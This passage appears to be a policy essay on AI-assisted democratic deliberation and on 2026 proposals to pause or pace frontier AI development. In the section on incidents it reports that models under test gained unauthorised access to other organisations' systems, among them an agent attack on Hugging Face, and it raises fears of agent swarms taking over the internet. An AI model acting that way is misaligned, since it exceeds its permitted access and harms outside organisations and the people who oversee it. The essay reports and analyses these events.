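The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In a letter to *Science*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, without realising how much depended on its designers' choices (MINT Lab, *Letter in Science*, 2025). An experiment could test this by telling some groups that a person had written the machine's statements.

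Others object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays an argument by Volpe that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system built to maximise agreement may work against the free exchange he valued. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine gives humans a secondary role. Members of a group never speak to each other, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this loses the relationships people build in person. That loss matters little when a ministry wants to know which parts of a draft rule people can accept, but it might matter a great deal in a country divided over immigration.

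The results also do not carry over to ordinary chatbots, such as one an official might use to summarize a thousand comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summaries by language models tend to under-represent minority views. The Habermas Machine avoided this in its tests, probably because of its simulated election and round of criticism, which ordinary chatbots lack. The developers report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

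### Advice and binding decisions

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks democratic processes by how much power an authority, such as a company or government, has handed over. The scale runs from L0, where the authority decides alone, to L5, where the public also controls when and how to use these processes.

Developers' own exercises have stayed near the bottom of the scale. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to use Polis to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. The company edited the results and trained a research model on them. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used only one of the public's clauses, on respect for disability rights, to train a model it released. They place the exercise at L1 because Anthropic chose what to use. It would have reached L2 if the company had set rules in advance for accepting or rejecting the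 public's principles.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to build prototypes for democratic input, but did not promise to follow the public's input. In August 2025 it compared its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people it had surveyed. It made some of the changes they favoured but not others. Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI was also advisory. It put people into small discussion groups at random and surveyed their opinions, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026).

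The table uses the definitions of Ovadya and colleagues, who themselves placed Anthropic's principles and the Meta examples. The other placements apply their definitions to cases they did not discuss.

| Level | What the public process does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone | Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause |
| L1 | Advises | EPFL assembly; vTaiwan; Anthropic's principles; OpenAI's survey; Meta's forums |
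| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under preset rules | None of the AI exercises described here |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | New Zealand's 1993 referendum |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition is met | Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts; Swiss referendums on constitutional amendments |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | None of the AI exercises described here |

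The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts, has real power over individual cases, but Meta did not design it to represent the public, so a high level does not make a process democratic. Ovadya and colleagues also warn that being bound by a process is risky if its members were badly informed or unrepresentative. The Habermas Machine's virtual assembly is not in the table because it was an experiment and no authority was waiting for its advice.

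There is also a democratic case against giving assemblies the final word. The political theorist Cristina Lafont argues that everyone else would have to defer blindly to a few people picked at random. In her words, "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." British Columbia avoided this in 2004. Its government promised in advance to put an assembly's proposal for a new voting system to a referendum, so the assembly controlled the text but voters made the final decision. In 2005 almost 58% of voters supported the proposal, short of the required 60%.

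A company can also go back on a promise to obey the public, just as Anthropic went back on its commitment to pause. Ovadya and colleagues think companies should still hold such exercises, because they can respond faster than governments can regulate. The exercises make sense for questions like how a chatbot should discuss politics, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether to train a dangerous model, because the company would then be under the most pressure to ignore the answer.

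### Control over the question

Belgium's government held a panel on AI while it chaired the Council of the European Union in 2024. Agence Europe (2024) reported that the government selected 60 people from 16,000 invitations. They met over three weekends in eight weeks and produced nine key messages.

Petit and Oleart observed the panel and concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that it mostly lent support to existing policy. The organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe, which excluded the question of whether to develop it. The first session took place 11 weeks after EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. More than 40 experts took part, but Petit and Oleart saw none from trade unions or digital rights groups. When early sessions produced a lot of criticism of AI, the organisers changed the choice of experts for the last session to "re-balance" it.

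This judgment comes from two observers who are critical of such panels in general, and they cannot show what the members would have concluded after hearing different experts. But changing the experts was a serious fault whatever its effect, because the organisers did it in response to the members' opinions.

The Swiss assembly raises a milder version of the same concern. The EPFL AI Center organised and helped fund the event, and one of its professors gave the main introduction to AI. The members then recommended lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. On average, they also left with a more favourable view of AI. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and there is no sign that anyone steered them, but an organiser with no stake in the result would have been better.

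One remedy is to let citizens set the agenda. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council chosen by lot has picked the subjects for citizens' assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament must respond to the assemblies' recommendations.

AI tools create a further conflict of interest. If an assembly on regulating Google used Google's software to write its conclusions, the company would have some influence over its own rules. In the Swiss survey, only 10% of people had high trust in technology companies to develop AI responsibly. A public body could probably avoid depending on these companies by training its own system on an openly available model, and it could publish how the system works. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their specially trained system, based on a small and fairly old model, worked better than a much newer general model given instructions.

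### AI in government drafting

Governments already use AI to read public comments and write text, two slow parts of rule-making. In May 2025 the British government reported that its Consult tool had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, finding nearly the same themes as officials had. It projected that the tool could save 75,000 days of work a year across government. Later that year it reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and that people then spent 22 hours checking the results. Both reports came from the government that built the tool.

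American officials have tried to go further. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the housing department had used an AI tool to review 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks. A department employee said the tool had misread the law in several places. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. An employee who attended a demonstration recalled that Gemini's draft seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation.

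Mistakes like these can waste more time than the tool saves. US agencies must respond to significant public comments, and if they do not, a court can strike down the rule and the agency would have to start again. The objection that matters most in court may come from a single engineer, and such a comment is easy to miss because language models tend to under-represent minority views.

AI also makes comments easier to produce. In 2017, a US consultation on internet regulation received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Today's chatbots, which did not exist then, can word every fake comment differently. Some of the time AI saves in reading comments will therefore go to sorting real ones from fake ones.

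Team Mirai, a Japanese political party founded in 2025, uses AI at an earlier stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes how a chatbot asks a citizen about a problem and drafts a proposal, which goes to the party only if the citizen confirms it. If enough people back the idea, the party's legislators may submit it to parliament. The party won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026. Many of its bills are uncontroversial, such as offering men the HPV vaccine, and the party takes no position of its own on divisive issues.

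### Could AI speed up democracy as much as research?

A 2026 paper by the developers of the Habermas Machine begins with the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Patients, doctors and advocates took 20 years to agree on a better system. The paper suggests that AI could make consultation of this quality much faster.

How much AI can speed up a democratic process depends on which steps it can shorten. If AI removes a share *s* of the total time, the process becomes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. To match that speedup, a democratic process would have to take half as long. Ireland took 19 months to get from its assembly's first meeting to the abortion referendum, and the assembly accounted for about six of them. Reducing the assembly's time to zero would have made the whole process only about 1.5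 times as fast.

Within an assembly, AI mainly saves staff time. It can draft summaries overnight, and organisers of EU panels already use it to help build recommendations across 24 languages. But as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention still limits the process.

The system that paper describes tries to remove this limit by giving each person an AI agent that learns their views and argues for them online. Users can read what their agent said and correct it. This could gather existing opinions very quickly, but users would skip the part of an assembly in which people hear new evidence and change their minds. An assembly's recommendation carries weight largely because ordinary people took the time to think about it, whereas in research a proof is equally useful whether or not a person spent months on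 it.

Organisers could save more time by changing the schedule. The average assembly meets on nine days in 17 weeks, mostly because its members have jobs and families. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it nearly doubles during those 17 weeks. A government that paid members to take leave could fit all nine days into two weeks. At that rate, the horizon would grow by less than 10% during the assembly. Some members would find this schedule harder to attend, and everyone would have less time to reflect between sessions.

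Recruitment takes several more weeks, but a government could do that in advance. It could keep a pool of people chosen by lot and a balanced list of experts, and call an assembly when a model crossed a set capability threshold. The assembly would start automatically, as in L4, but elected representatives would still make the decision and would have to vote on the recommendations by a fixed date.

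Legislators would first have to agree to that deadline, and those who benefit from delay have little reason to. Fifty-seven people took part in a Polis poll at a July 2026 workshop for researchers and builders of such tools. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, they agreed most widely with a prediction that most of today's AI tools for cooperation will fail because of real political incentives.

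## Slowing AI development to give institutions time

Slowing AI development is meant to give legislatures and agencies time to act at their usual pace before transformative AI arrives, rather than speeding politics up through AI-assisted deliberation or reserve pools of citizens. In the second half of 2026, AI company staff, a chief executive, campaigners and members of Congress proposed versions of this. Some only want governments to work out how a slowdown could be done, while others want a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most fields.

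### The incidents and the companies' pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The best known incident was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its own successors.

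The companies' own pauses were short. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July attack had forced the company to pause model training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

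OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models in late September and said it would resume only when it was confident in new safeguards, the Associated Press reported. By mid-November, it was arranging for METR to examine its largest reinforcement-learning run, which suggests that large-scale training had resumed or soon would. Pauses of a few weeks give legislators very little time. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law six days after ministers introduced it, but no legislature has passed a frontier AI law that quickly.

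### The proposals

The first and mildest proposal was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures that employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* points out. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

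The signatories turned to government because each company faces what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. A company that carries on can gain customers if its rivals slow down, and avoids losing customers if they don't. So every company has a reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown.

Amodei went further in September, arguing that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Companies would keep training models, so he distinguishes this "pacing"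 from a halt.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and the government could block models it judged unsafe.

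The waiting period would slow development only a little at an ordinary pace, but a great deal in the runaway case that Amodei fears. If a company takes a year to build each model, a 90-day wait adds at most a quarter to that time, and less in practice because staff can keep working with older models. If AI could build its own successor in 30 days, the same wait would make each round four times as long.

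The advocacy group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20 October, with partners including the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. In the first week of December, the group launched a campaign costing at least $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, enough time to write good legislation.

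The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would permanently prohibit superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill's prospects in the Republican-controlled Congress as poor. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

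Supporters of the ban have defined the systems it would cover in two ways. A summary quoted by MeriTalk covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A system that only matched human performance, which is roughly what the leading developers say they want to build, would be illegal under the first definition but could be legal under the second.

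The longest pause would work through hardware. In October, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers switch from AI chips that can train models to "inference-only" chips, which would let people keep using existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Two of the researchers told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that the pause might last ten years.

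| Proposal | What would slow or stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | — |
| Amodei | Use of new models to build their successors; development that fails safety thresholds | An extra year or two |
| Irreplaceable | All frontier development | Long enough for Congress to legislate |
| Sanders and Casar | Advanced AI development; superintelligence | Until the new department's rules are ready; permanently |
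| Inference-only chips | Training of new frontier models | About ten years |

### What the companies have done since October

In his second essay, Amodei announced two steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). It also imposes a 14-day ban on using a new model that advances the frontier to help with research on future models, except for safety work.

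Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to release frontier models after September, and that Anthropic's latest came out in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Google and OpenAI keep their usual pace, Anthropic's six-week delay will not slow frontier development overall.

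### How much difference a delay would make

The simple model of the race between reform and AI can include a delay. Suppose that everyone holds transformative AI back by *d* years, and that *d* is at least as long as the lag *L* between a reform's adoption and its start. As before, *m_R* and *m_A* are the median waits for the reform and for AI. Then

P(reform takes effect first) = 1 − 2^(−(*d*−*L*)/*m_R*) × *m_R*/(*m_A* + *m_R*)

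The reform fails only if AI comes before adoption in the original race (the fraction at the end) and the legislature then does not adopt the reform in the remaining *d* − *L* years (the power of two).

The table uses an assumed median of four years until transformative AI. The structural reform has a median wait of 10 years and a lag of two years, and the statute a median wait of 18 months and a lag of one year. A delay shorter than the lag shortens the lag in the original formula.

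| Delay to AI | Structural reform in time | Statute in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 61% |
| Six weeks | 21% | 62% |
| One year | 24% | 73% |
| Two years | 29% | 83% |
| Ten years | 59% | Over 99% |

Two years of delay would raise the statute's chance of passing in time by 22 percentage points, but the structural reform's by only 9. Without a delay, the reform would have to do about three times as much good as the statute to be equally worthwhile, and with two years of delay it would still have to do 2.9 times as much. A delay of the length Amodei wants would therefore mainly help people trying to pass AI laws. People who want a new voting system first would need a delay closer to that of the ten-year chip plan.

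Pacing might also slow AI development throughout instead of delaying it by a fixed period. If AI developed at half its expected rate, the median wait for transformative AI would rise from four years to eight. The structural reform would then have a 37% chance of being completed in time, and the statute 77%. The statute does better under a fixed two-year delay, which rules out transformative AI for those two years, whereas slower progress leaves some chance that it arrives that early.

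These figures are only illustrative, and they depend especially on the assumption that legislators would be equally motivated with or without a delay. If a pause made the problem seem less urgent and doubled the statute's median wait to three years, its chance with a two-year delay would be 66%, barely above the 61% without a delay. The gain would also disappear if some leading developers ignored the slowdown.

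### A pause needs slow institutions too

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Those same institutions would have to enact a compulsory slowdown. *Transformer*'s *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* raised the problem of slow institutions in response to an earlier essay, in which he favoured transparency rules first and binding ones later. California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a transparency law, so *Transformer* saw little reason to expect stricter rules within a year.

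In his essay calling for AI development to be paced, Amodei acknowledged that passing laws takes time, and he wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). But he accepted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Companies that agree to slow down together could face antitrust suits.

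The AI Futures Project argues that the US government could already, with almost no preparation, require American companies to pace development. A commenter replies that no law permits this and that passing one would take too long. The commenter is probably right about a general order to slow down. Even the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to increase production, might not let a president stop training.

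President Trump is another obstacle. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Democrats will control Congress from January, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that he can still veto a law. A pause might therefore have to wait for his successor in January 2029.

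A pause could begin sooner than ordinary regulation, because legislators could write a short ban on training above a set size much faster than detailed safety standards, and the ban could take effect at once. If the median wait for passage were 18 months, with no lag afterward, the ban would have a 73% chance of taking effect before transformative AI arrives in the four-year case, compared with 61% for the audit law. But a ban would restrict the industry much more than an audit law, so it would probably take longer to pass. With a median wait of five years, its chance would fall to 44%.

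#### The nuclear freeze as a model

Irreplaceable models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement. In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought the public would support a simple demand on both countries more readily than technical campaigns against individual weapons. Just over two years later, about a million people rallied for a freeze in New York. Ballot measures supporting it went before roughly a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere they were held, according to The Nation's *Freeze AI!* (2026).

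Critics thought the simplicity was a weakness. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". The superpowers never adopted the freeze, though the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting it in 1983. The first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles was signed in December 1987. Even if the movement deserves much of the credit for that treaty, the signing came more than seven years after Forsberg's proposal. The precedent is good evidence that a campaign can change public opinion within two years, but much weaker evidence that governments will then act in time.

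### Competition with China

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies slowed down for a year or two, they could lose that lead entirely. This is why he wants China either to slow down too or to fall further behind, and why he supports the chip measures in the defence bill.

The two aims conflict to some extent. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development" through technological barriers. A government that sees a safety proposal as part of an effort to hold it back has little reason to accept limits on itself.

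Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping. Another exchange is due by November. The channel would help if an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and attacked systems in the other, but it doesn't commit either government to slowing AI development. Nautilus reports that both have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

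In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei does, particularly because a Chinese company that caught up might not be able to push the frontier much further. He also notes that the objection about China applies to a pause by one country, so he wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If Amodei would still oppose it, China is not his main reason.

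### Checking compliance

Evaluators inside American companies could, with enough access, confirm that a training run had stopped. China would probably not admit American evaluators to its laboratories, so an international agreement would need evidence that inspectors could collect some other way.

Chips are the most promising candidate, because few companies can make the most advanced ones and training a frontier model takes a very large number of them. The inference-only plan relies on this, since inspectors would watch a small number of factories rather than every programmer. But chips already in data centres could still train models, so governments would need to control those too.

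Better methods would also weaken any limit based on hardware. The middle estimate is that the computation language models need for a given capability has halved every eight months. If that continued for ten years, the same capability would need about 1/33,000 of the computation it needs now. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because many improvements come from experiments on large models. Still, a hardware limit looks much more reliable for two years than for ten.

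Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that treaties can slow AI development. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The article credits American military protection more than the treaty for keeping US allies from building their own. This is a fair warning against relying on a treaty alone. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, so nine today is not obviously a failure. A treaty meant to give governments time to legislate would also need to last only a few years.

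### The costs of delay

The most direct drawback of slowing AI development is that people would wait longer for its benefits. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He has also put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press.

As a rough calculation, suppose that AI's benefits would be worth the same amount every year for 100 years, and that a catastrophe would eliminate all of them. A two-year delay would leave 98 years of benefits, so it would break even if it lowered the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 23.5%. For someone who counts only the next 10 years, perhaps because they are ill, the delay would have to lower the risk to about 6%. Two people who accept the same estimate of the risk could therefore disagree about a delay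 because they count different numbers of years.

Critics also object to the people who would control a slowdown. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said that Amodei has much to offer on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the large companies to write the rules and use them to keep others out. Court review and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them would reduce the risk of officials abusing their control. Company influence over the rules is harder to remove, because only the largest developers know enough to advise on the technical details.

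Casar argues that slowing down is not enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz argues that a developer could technically comply with Amodei's proposed risk assessments while hiding its real problems, and that Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build such systems safely. If these critics are right, extra time would delay the danger without reducing it.

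If companies accumulated chips and ideas during a pause, progress could also jump when it ended. Stopping the production of training chips would reduce this risk, but banning only training would not.

The Sanders bill also addresses the risk that legislators and officials might waste the time. Its pause would last until the new department had rules in place, giving companies a reason to want those rules quickly, as waste companies did when Congress threatened in 1984 to ban burying untreated waste. A president who opposed the pause could still end it early by having the department approve weak rules.
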